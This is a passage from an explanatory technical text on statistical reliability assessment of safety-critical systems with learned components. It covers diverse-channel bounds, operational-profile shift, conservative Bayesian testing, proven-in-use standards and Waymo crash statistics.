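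An assessor knows neither probability exactly, and a single discovery can change both estimates. For example, a failure of the complex channel in testing may suggest that the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, in which case the simple channel may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the chance of a problem common to both channels, such as a wrong requirement or a shared part:

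chance of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, in line with a recommended limit for common-cause faults in the British nuclear industry. The table's first row is their example, and the second comes from *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a short account of the method.

| Common causes (C) | Complex channel fails | Simple channel is imperfect | System fails at most |
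|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |

All three results are in the SIL 4 band for functions with rare demands. From the first row to the last, the product of the two channels' probabilities falls a thousandfold, but the result only halves, because common causes dominate it.

A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows how separate channels can share a cause of failure. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the one rated healthier was in charge. A fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Two engines stopped over Europe although other tanks still held plenty of fuel, and the crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Whether anyone saw the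 monitor's alarm depended on the same flawed health rating that had left the faulty computer in charge.

### Learned channels with a simple monitor

Littlewood and Rushby's argument can apply when the complex channel is a neural network, although they do not discuss that case. It requires only a failure probability for that channel, which developers can measure on representative demands. The conditions on the other channel are harder to meet, because it must be simple enough that an assessor can believe it has no faults, and it must bring the system to a safe state without relying on the network.

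The factory truck described earlier, with its learned planner and simple braking check, comes close to this arrangement. For a monitor that watches a continuously running channel, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the channel's hourly failure rate by the chance that the monitor is imperfect, then add the failure rate of any parts the two share. The planner drives toward a person once in ten hours. If an assessor is 99.9% sure that the braking check has no design faults, the bound on the truck's failure rate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is 100 times the limit for SIL 2. If the planner did so once in 1,000 hours, the truck would just meet the limit.

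The planner's error rate matters here because the bound assumes that a faulty braking check never works. It hardly mattered in the earlier calculation, which took the check's failure rate as known. Tests could justify a lower figure by showing that the check catches nearly all of the planner's errors, but the assessor would then have to ask again whether the check tends to fail in the same situations as the planner.

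A monitor needs correct sensors and rules as well as correct code. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. As specified, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible, so it classified the correct readings as a data fault and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong standard for a rule that infers external events from sensor data. Such a rule works better in some situations than in others, so engineers have to estimate how often it is wrong.

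This excludes most monitors that need to recognise objects. The pedestrian monitor that Yang and Wang tested missed 2 of 31 failures, so it is certainly imperfect. Its p_B is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than the failure probability of the detector alone. The same applies to BMW's three sensor channels and to all six channels of the freight train, including the three that use conventional image processing. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the result to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but a channel that misses 4% of obstacles is far from quasi-perfect. For these systems, engineers still have to measure how often the channels fail together.

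## Whether test results hold in use: operational profiles, shift and Bayesian claims

Test results describe the mix of situations in the test, whether engineers test one sensor channel or six together. A component's failure rate depends on its operational profile, the mix of situations it meets in use, so the same network can meet its target on one railway line and miss it on another. Engineers therefore have to ask whether the test matched the profile and whether the profile will stay the same.

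### A change in the weather

The detector from the earlier example misses 1% of obstacles in clear air and 10% in fog. Its overall miss rate is therefore 1.45% on a line where 5% of encounters occur in fog, and 3.7% on a line where 30% do. If the limit is 2%, the railway can use this detector only on lines where fog accounts for at most 11% of encounters.

A team that recorded its results by weather can recalculate the miss rate for a new line without new tests, but the result is less certain. Suppose the test contained 10,000 obstacles, 500 of them in fog. If 5% of obstacles on a line are in fog, as in the test, the estimated miss rate of 1.45% has a margin of error of about 0.23 percentage points. If 30% are in fog, the margin grows to 0.8 points, because most of the expected misses are then in fog, where the team tested only 500 obstacles.

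The team can correct for distribution shift by recalculating from the old results only if the mix of conditions is all that changes. If the fog on the new line is also denser and the detector misses 20% of obstacles in it, the overall miss rate is 6.7%, but the team can't calculate this from the old data. If the test contained no snow, the team has no miss rate for snow to put into the calculation.

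### Weighting thousands of small regions

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the calculation from two kinds of weather to thousands of small regions of possible inputs, which they call cells. They build on an earlier method by Zhao and others. The result is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input:

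λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the share of inputs in use that fall into cell i, and λᵢ is the network's error rate within that cell. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use from a sample of operational data.
3. Give the network random inputs from each cell and count the wrong answers.
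4. Multiply each error rate by the cell's share, add up the results, and work out how uncertain the total is.

The first step relies on the observation that images in a collection with different correct labels usually differ by some minimum amount. A slightly altered picture of a pipe is therefore still a picture of a pipe, so one labelled image can supply the correct answer for many test inputs close to it.

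Dong and colleagues tried the method on the Siemens Mobility challenge mentioned earlier, dividing the square that contains the points into 62,500 cells. The average error rate was 0.30% with the cells weighted equally and 0.49% with them weighted by the operational profile. The second figure is higher because the points cluster near the border between the classes, where the network makes most of its errors.

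The weighted figure still looks too low. The network got 1.8% of the test points wrong, which estimates the same probability if those points came from the same profile. One likely reason is that many cells contain no data. In an empty cell, the method treats the network's most frequent answer as correct, so a cell that the network gets entirely wrong counts as nearly free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network does very badly in some regions, and those are the regions that matter most for safety.

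Images have far too many possible cells to test them all, so the researchers compress each image to a handful of numbers, estimate the profile from the compressed data and test a random sample of cells. They also need data that represent actual use. Training sets often don't, because developers include extra examples of rare objects so that the network learns them. The engineers then have to reweight the data using expert knowledge or records from similar products.

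### An underwater inspection vehicle

Dong and colleagues derive the acceptable error rate from the hazards of the whole system. A team first examines the flows of information in the machine and asks what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. It links the causes it finds to their consequences in a fault tree, then adjusts the allowed probability of each basic failure until the accident at the top of the tree is rare enough.

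Their main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes. It has to recognise six kinds of object, keep a safe distance from them and dock by itself. If the detector misclassifies an object, the vehicle may steer erratically and come too close. The detector's mean average precision on test images was 0.917, with average precision for each kind of object ranging from 0.843 for an oil barrel to 0.993 for a gas tank. This score reflects both missed objects and false detections, so engineers can't use it as an error probability in a fault tree, and the researchers estimated the probability of misclassification separately.

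They did not set a numerical target for the vehicle. They would base one on how safely human divers and remote operators do the same work, but such records are scarce. Invented figures can show how the calculation would continue. Suppose the operator accepts one loss of safe distance in 1,000 missions and allots half of this to misclassification. The vehicle passes 20 objects per mission, and acoustic guidance corrects nine out of ten wrong approaches:

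allowed misclassifications per object = 0.0005 ÷ (20 × 0.1) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

The detector may then misclassify one object in 4,000.

Dong and colleagues also trained a second version of the detector on deliberately disturbed images. Its mean average precision fell to 0.854, but its estimated probability of misclassification also fell. The same training worked less well for a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. The robot's score fell from 0.988 to 0.801, and they warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

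### Combining a test record with prior confidence

Even with a representative profile, the classical rule requires very long tests. An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing starts, and Bayesian methods use this knowledge. The assessor states a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results to get the probability that the system meets its limit. Classical 95% confidence describes the test and does not give this probability.

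Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare or absent, the answer depends heavily on its details. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor of a self-driving car has to justify three things before the road tests:

- ε, the fatality rate per mile that the developers aimed for
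- θ, the assessor's confidence that the car has achieved it
- a floor that no car can beat, since even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre

Infinitely many priors agree with these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the true rate is below some limit p. If the tests were free of fatalities, this worst prior has only two possible rates. It places the probability θ at exactly ε, because among cars that meet the goal, the worst one is least likely to have such a clean record. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because among cars that violate the limit, the best one is most likely to have a clean record. After n miles without a fatality:

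confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For 95% confidence, the required distance is approximately:

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the American rate for human drivers, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, and assume that the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer. They give the distances for prior confidences of 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from the formula.

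| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles to show it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The classical requirement is 275 million miles, about as many as an assessor who starts with even odds would need. A sceptical assessor needs more, and a confident one needs a quarter of the classical figure.

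The saving disappears for claims close to the developers' goal, and no amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal. The method is more practical for modest targets. For a farm vehicle with a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a limit of 10⁻³, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 830 failure-free miles, rather than the 3,000 needed under the classical rule.

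With the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ that Zhao and colleagues use, a single fatality raises the total miles required by their formula from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior is now one in which a car that meets its goal is as safe as the floor allows. Such a car would almost never have a fatality, so the one that happened suggests that the car isn't that safe. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the total is about 920 million miles. The choice of floor made no difference for the clean record, but it now changes the total by more than 600 million miles, and nobody can measure the floor precisely. The classical rule would require about 435 million miles with one fatality.

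### Moving to another city

A company that has tested in one city may want to operate in another. Zhao and colleagues have the assessor add a fourth belief, the confidence that the car will be at least as safe in the new city. Suppose the car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in the first city, which is enough there for an assessor with 90% prior confidence:

| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car | Further fatality-free miles in the new city |
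|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the car needed in the first city, where the assessor started with a direct reason to believe the car met its goal. In the new city, the assessor has only the weaker belief that the car is no worse than it was in the first.

More driving in the first city helps only up to a point. With 80% confidence, a very long clean record there eventually increases the distance required in the new city. With such a record, the car is probably even safer in the first city than its goal requires, and under the worst prior this is because the first city is unusually easy.

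### When success lowers confidence

These formulas assume that each test, or each mile, is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt this assumption. Its model has a second unknown, the chance that one failure immediately follows another. The assessor states how likely it is that failures cluster, and the method again looks for the worst prior.

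In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a protection system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The claim is that it fails on at most one in 10,000, the limit for SIL 4. The table uses the paper's formula and adds an invented 1% prior chance that the test results are positively correlated.

| Tests without failure | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
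|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Confidence falls after about the first 50,000 tests because a longer run without failures is stronger evidence that the test results are correlated. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only one chance in 22,000 of passing a million tests if the results are independent. But if they are perfectly correlated, a system that passes the first test passes them all, even if it is slightly too unreliable for SIL 4. Salako and Zhao suggest that this could happen in practice if the test cases are all easy or the program that checks the answers overlooks failures.

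The effect can be large even after a moderate number of tests. In another of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, an assessor can be 99% confident that the system fails on fewer than 4.7 in 100,000 demands. If the assessor starts with even a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, that bound rises to one in ten demands.

If the system might have no faults, that could explain a long record without failures, and further successes never lower confidence. This reasoning can apply to a simple reactor protection system, but not to a neural network with a known error rate. Oddly, a few early failures can help, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation between test results. Confidence can then approach 100% again, though only after many more successful tests.

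These are worst cases, so they don't imply that long testing usually makes a system less trustworthy. But the team should check its test cases and its answer checker before it collects many more successful results, especially for camera networks, whose results on successive images are clearly correlated.

### Predicting the next demands

An assessor may care less about the failure rate than about whether the system will handle its next few demands. Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve this problem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* for an assessor who can only say how likely the failure probability is to fall within each of a set of ranges.

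They compare the result with the one from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely. Under that prior, 4,602 demands without failure are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and search for the worst prior that fits. This raises the requirement to 46,861 demands. Most of the apparent reduction in testing came from the uniform prior's exact shape, which few assessors could defend.

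After one failure, the requirement is 52,320 demands, which is finite only because the second boundary is low enough. If that boundary were 10⁻³, no number of later successes would be enough. The assessor could at best become sure that the failure probability is no higher than 10⁻³, and a system at that boundary has only a 95.5% chance of handling 46 demands without failure.

The worst prior for this question differs from the worst prior for a claim about the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues had already warned that assessors who reuse one question's prior for another can get an over-optimistic answer while believing they are being cautious.

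### Logs that don't separate false alarms from misses

A failure log may also leave out information that the assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether a self-driving car may carry out its planned manoeuvre. The monitor can intervene without need (a false alarm) or miss a danger, but some logs record only that it was wrong, not which kind of error it made.

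They derive the lowest confidence an assessor can justify in four situations, which differ in whether the log separates the two kinds of error and whether the assessor sets a floor for each kind or only for their total. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor makes at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per decision, and the separate floors are 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind. As long as no errors occur, all four situations require the same number of successes for a given claim.

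The results diverge after one error. Suppose the monitor makes a mistake after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, which had been enough for 95% confidence in a particular limit. The table shows how many more correct decisions it needs to restore that confidence.

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions required |
|---|---|
| Only that an error occurred | About 10¹⁰ |
| Which kind it was, with a separate floor for each kind | About 10¹³ |
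| Which kind it was, with a floor only for the total | No number is enough |

The more detailed log leads to a more pessimistic answer because a good monitor could make nearly all of its errors in one direction. If a monitor that meets its target would almost never raise a false alarm, then a false alarm is strong evidence that this monitor doesn't meet it. If the assessor doesn't set a separate minimum rate for false alarms, a good monitor might never raise one, and a single false alarm removes all confidence that this monitor meets its target. A log without error types doesn't show this possibility, so even the conservative method can be too optimistic when applied to it.

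The factor of 1,000 comes from an illustrative example with an error rate far below any measured for a camera network. Salako and Muhammad also did not derive the target from a vehicle's accident rate. But their remedy applies at any error rate. If the log doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses, the assessor should calculate the confidence for every possible division between the two and use the lowest result.

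Recording the type can be difficult because, when the monitor intervenes and the car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to reconstruct the situation in a simulation to decide whether braking was necessary, and the simulation may be wrong. The analysis assumes that these labels are correct.

### Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

An operator can watch for shift while the system is in use. Dong and colleagues propose continually re-estimating the operational profile from incoming data and adding a method that detects sudden changes. This needs no labels, so it takes fairly little work. It could show that fog has become more common on a line, but the operator would need labelled images to find out whether the detector now misses more obstacles in that fog.

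A second kind of monitor checks each image and hands control to a fallback if the image is too unlike the training data. As an invented example, suppose a train's obstacle detector misses 1% of obstacles in familiar scenes and 30% in unfamiliar ones. The monitor recognises 90% of the unfamiliar scenes as unfamiliar, and each time it does, the train slows enough to be safe.

| Share of unfamiliar encounters | Missed without the monitor | Missed with the monitor |
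|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 1.2% |

The monitor keeps the miss rate nearly constant when the surroundings change, but it slows the train in 9% of encounters on the second line. It doesn't help with obstacles the detector misses in ordinary-looking scenes, such as a moss-covered boulder beside a green embankment. The 90% figure is itself a test result for certain kinds of unfamiliar scene, and it may be lower for others.

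A prior about the failure rate under one operational profile does not cover a change in that profile. An assessor who knew exactly how often a detector fails in one city would still need a further reason to expect a similar rate in another, and nobody can give such a reason for a change that nobody has thought of. Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict their results to the periods between significant changes in the software or its environment.

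### How much of the argument rests on the prior

A critic can object that the result depends mostly on the prior. In the self-driving car example, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 95% confident needs none, having already assumed the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 1993 about claims that go far beyond the length of a test. Salako and Muhammad concede in their 2025 paper that for very high reliability targets, the partial priors "strongly influence the inference".

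They reply that the method is only as conservative as the stated beliefs and observations allow. If one failure reduces the assessor's confidence to zero, the earlier evidence was too weak to rule out a very unreliable system. The method also leaves the prior open to inspection, so a regulator who doubts the 90% can use 50% instead and see the requirement rise to 273 million miles. Such assumptions would be harder to see in a complete prior that an engineer chose for mathematical convenience.

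The reply convincingly defends the calculation, but somebody still has to justify the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues look for support in simple safety subsystems that stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also suggest counting how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later proved free of safety faults. Both kinds of evidence suit a braking check like the one on the factory truck much better than they suit a neural network. Nobody has a record that would justify 90% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a camera network on its own.

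## What credit field experience can earn

A company whose product has run for years may prefer to rely on its service record. Several standards let the company argue that a component is proven in use, meaning that it has worked long enough without a dangerous failure to show that it meets its target. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* lists similar routes in IEC 61508, in the process-industry standard IEC 61511 and in DO-254, aviation's guideline for electronic hardware. The arithmetic is the same as for a failure-free test, but nobody controls the conditions in service, and some failures may go unrecorded.

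### Hours required at each level

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 covers statistical evidence for software. At 95% confidence, it requires the same number of hours as the failure-free tests described earlier, from 300,000 hours at SIL 1 to 300 million at SIL 4. At 99% confidence, the factor of 3 becomes 4.6, so the range is 460,000 to 460 million hours.

Published figures don't always follow this scale. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, a factor of 100 apart, although the limits for the two levels are a factor of 1,000 apart. The mismatch arises because the first figure supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict edge of the SIL 1 band, and the second supports 10⁻⁸, the lenient edge of the SIL 4 band. Using the strict edge for both would give 3 million and 3 billion hours. Analog Devices mentions a possible reason for using the strict edge: the component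 is only part of a safety function, so it should get a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate.

For cars, ISO 26262-8 limits the rate of incidents that the item caused, that were reported to the manufacturer, and that could have violated a safety goal. The limits for ASIL B to D are a tenth of the hardware limits given earlier. The standard requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the factor from 3 to 1.2.

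| Level | Limit per hour | Incident-free hours at 70% confidence | Incident-free hours at 95% confidence | Miles at 25 mph for 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 300 million | 3 billion |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 3 billion | 30 billion |

A part installed in a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, accumulates the 1.2 billion hours needed for ASIL D in three years. But 70% confidence is a weak standard, because a part whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing.

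Field hours count only if the item has not changed, the new conditions of use match the old ones, and the records include every failure. The worked example in ISO (2012), the guideline part of ISO 26262, therefore defines the item and analyses the changes to it before it addresses target values. If owners report only one failure in ten, a record with no reported failures has to be ten times as long to support the same claim.

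### An operating system offered for SIL 3

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a request that assessors often get. A client wants to use a real-time operating system, the program that schedules a computer's other programs, in a SIL 3 function. Its logs show about 100 million hours without a failure of that function, and by the usual formula 30 million would be enough at 95% confidence. The paper explains why applying the formula to the logged hours is not sufficient.

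The formula assumes independent runs, with inputs drawn from the same distribution as in future use. An operating system keeps state from the moment it starts, so one run lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything that arrives in between, including the timing. The same input sequence is very unlikely to occur twice, and the logs contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone would show that future sequences will follow the same distribution. Even restarting the system may not make runs independent, because the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared to seed random numbers.

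They insist that the old and new input distributions be identical, and they give the example of software that stops performing its critical function when a certain combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The service log contains no instance of that switch. If the new installation sends the combination once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, 1,000 times the SIL 3 limit, even though every other input is the same as before. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

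A strict requirement for identical distributions would exclude almost every service record. Engineers could use a weaker condition that limits the share of future demands of a kind the record doesn't cover. If that share is s, the failure probability can rise by at most s. For a SIL 3 function with rare demands, which may fail on at most one demand in 1,000, they would have to show that new kinds of demand make up well under one in 1,000.

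Some software meets the conditions more easily. A reactor protection program has independent runs if it returns to the same initial state after each demand. A neural network that examines one image at a time also keeps no memory of earlier inputs, but the conditions of stable surroundings and complete failure reports are harder for it to meet. For example, when a detector misses a pedestrian who is not in the car's path, usually nobody notices, so the failure goes unreported.

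### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are much easier to count than overlooked pedestrians. Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from its published crash rates and reductions. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts, and treat the human figures as known.

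| Crash outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports US regulators require, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas, for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding motorways. Waymo also weights the human figures by where in each city its taxis drive, because human crash rates vary between neighbourhoods. It does not adjust for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

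Waymo raises the human injury figure because it assumes that human drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the expected number would be about 696, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction, so they may understate the difference.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its taxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes compared with 169, a reduction of only 48%, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were 82 to 93% lower, so the lower total does not come at their expense.

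Waymo did the analysis itself, although its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers and outsiders can download the data. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo also cites a study of insurance data, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than for human drivers of recent car models, a stricter baseline than all drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the taxis drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The record is therefore strong evidence about injuries on those streets but provides little evidence about other roads.

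### Deaths and ASIL targets

Waymo includes deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category and considers its mileage too small for a separate result. At the national human rate of 2013, the one Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths. With 95% confidence, the same mileage would support these limits:

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Deaths per mile below |
|---|---|
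| 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The human rate was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so even a record without deaths would only just match it. National figures are also a poor baseline for city streets, as Waymo points out.

Showing that a component meets its integrity target takes far more driving. At 25 mph, Waymo's mileage amounts to about 10.9 million hours. Even if someone had checked every hour and found no incident caused by the component, the record would fall short of the 12 million hours needed for ASIL A. It would cover about an eleventh of the hours needed for ASIL B and C, and less than a hundredth of those needed for ASIL D.

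The fleet is growing, but not fast enough to change this soon. Quartz reported a total of over 220 million miles in March, so the taxis drove roughly 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, the 30 billion miles needed for ASIL D would take about 150 years.

### Success of the car and errors of a component

A component's errors can be missing from a vehicle's record because other components may catch them. Suppose a camera network misses one pedestrian in 100, and a lidar channel catches 99 of every 100 that the camera misses. The car then misses one in 10,000. A network that misses one in 1,000, paired with a lidar channel that catches nine in ten of those misses, gives the same result. A carmaker that wants to use the network in a car without lidar can't tell from the crash record which network it is buying. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require engineers to also find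 and count the failures that other components mask.

This requires a record of the component's own decisions. Salako and Muhammad would log each decision with the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data needed to judge it later. In their hypothetical example, one version of a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions in a narrow range of conditions, with two false alarms and two misses. If the decisions were independent, the two misses would support an upper limit of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per decision with 95% confidence. At ten decisions a second, a car makes 50,000 in 83 minutes, so judging them takes much more effort than collecting them. Analysts can still judge decisions on a large scale. In an American field trial of connected cars, researchers recorded data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts sorted the alerts into valid, false and missed ones.

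### Retrained networks

A retrained network is strictly a new item, because training can change its output for any image. Even if it makes fewer errors overall, the car can become less safe. Suppose an old network misses 200 of 100,000 obstacles, and a backup detects all but two of these. A new version misses only 100, but most are dark objects that the backup also has trouble detecting, so the backup misses ten of them. The car now misses five times as many obstacles, even though the network misses half as many.

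Waymo pools data from all its software releases, as is common in car safety research, so the result describes an average of past versions. It evaluates each new release separately before using it. Human drivers would have about ten serious crashes in 50 million miles, so if a single release had driven the latest 50 million miles without one, that would be good evidence about serious injuries. For deaths, a clean record over that distance would support only an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, more than five times the human rate.

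Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tried to forecast the next failure from the trend across versions. They used 51 months of data on Waymo test cars, which included 528 disengagements, when a human driver took over from the car. Waymo had published only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month. They then fitted several reliability growth models and corrected each for the bias in its earlier forecasts. Most of the corrected models put the median distance to the next disengagement at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

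Such forecasts help a company plan its tests, but they can't establish that the latest version is safe. An update could make the car much worse, and the forecasts would not reflect it until the next failure. Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety, since their number can fall because drivers trust the car more and step in less.

### Carrying evidence across a change

Proven-in-use arguments usually involve a change in the system or its environment. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, observe that these arguments rely on the record of a related system or environment, plus a further argument that connects it to the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, criticises the standards for inviting over-optimistic claims by not specifying how much weight the old record should get.

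*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates such a weight with conservative Bayesian inference. In its example, a car that has driven in a city in winter now drives there in summer, when 9% of scenarios are difficult instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000 is 84% if the winter record is ignored and 90% if 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are also counted. The paper estimates that those winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.

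The benefit may be smaller than that rise suggests, because the stated assumptions also allow a less favourable prior, under which the two figures are about 83% and 85%. The example keeps the software fixed, and the researchers leave updates to future work. For a retrained network, an assessor would need a reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, and a better average score on old test images is only part of that reason.

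### Staged deployment

Companies often start with a few vehicles and add more as the record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how fast they can do this. Instead of a failure rate, they calculate how much longer a fleet can operate with, say, a 95% chance of no mishap. The answer depends on the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults:

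| Prior confidence in no dangerous faults | Further operation with a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times the operation so far |
| 72% | 0.5 times |
| 82% | As much again |
| 92% | 5 times |

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. With 92% prior confidence, one year without a mishap covers the next five years if the fleet stays the same size, but only about a year and a half if a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate. In another example, five vehicles run for two years, and these 120 vehicle-months allow 600 more. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year, the allowance never falls below about 15 months of operation.

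The method suits vehicles with simple tasks in controlled places, such as the factory truck with its braking check. Nobody can claim that a road car's neural networks have no faults, so for road cars Bishop and colleagues start instead from confidence that the accident rate is low. An assessor who is 80% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, and who accepts a 10% risk of a mishap, could allow one test car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. They consider this approximation good for about the first million kilometres. The 10% risk is shared by other people on the road, who have not agreed to it.

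A single mishap removes all confidence in this model, and an update breaks the operating record unless engineers can show that the new version is at least as safe. Bishop and colleagues warn that trying to remove defects from a learned system might only make its failure probability fluctuate, with no lasting improvement.
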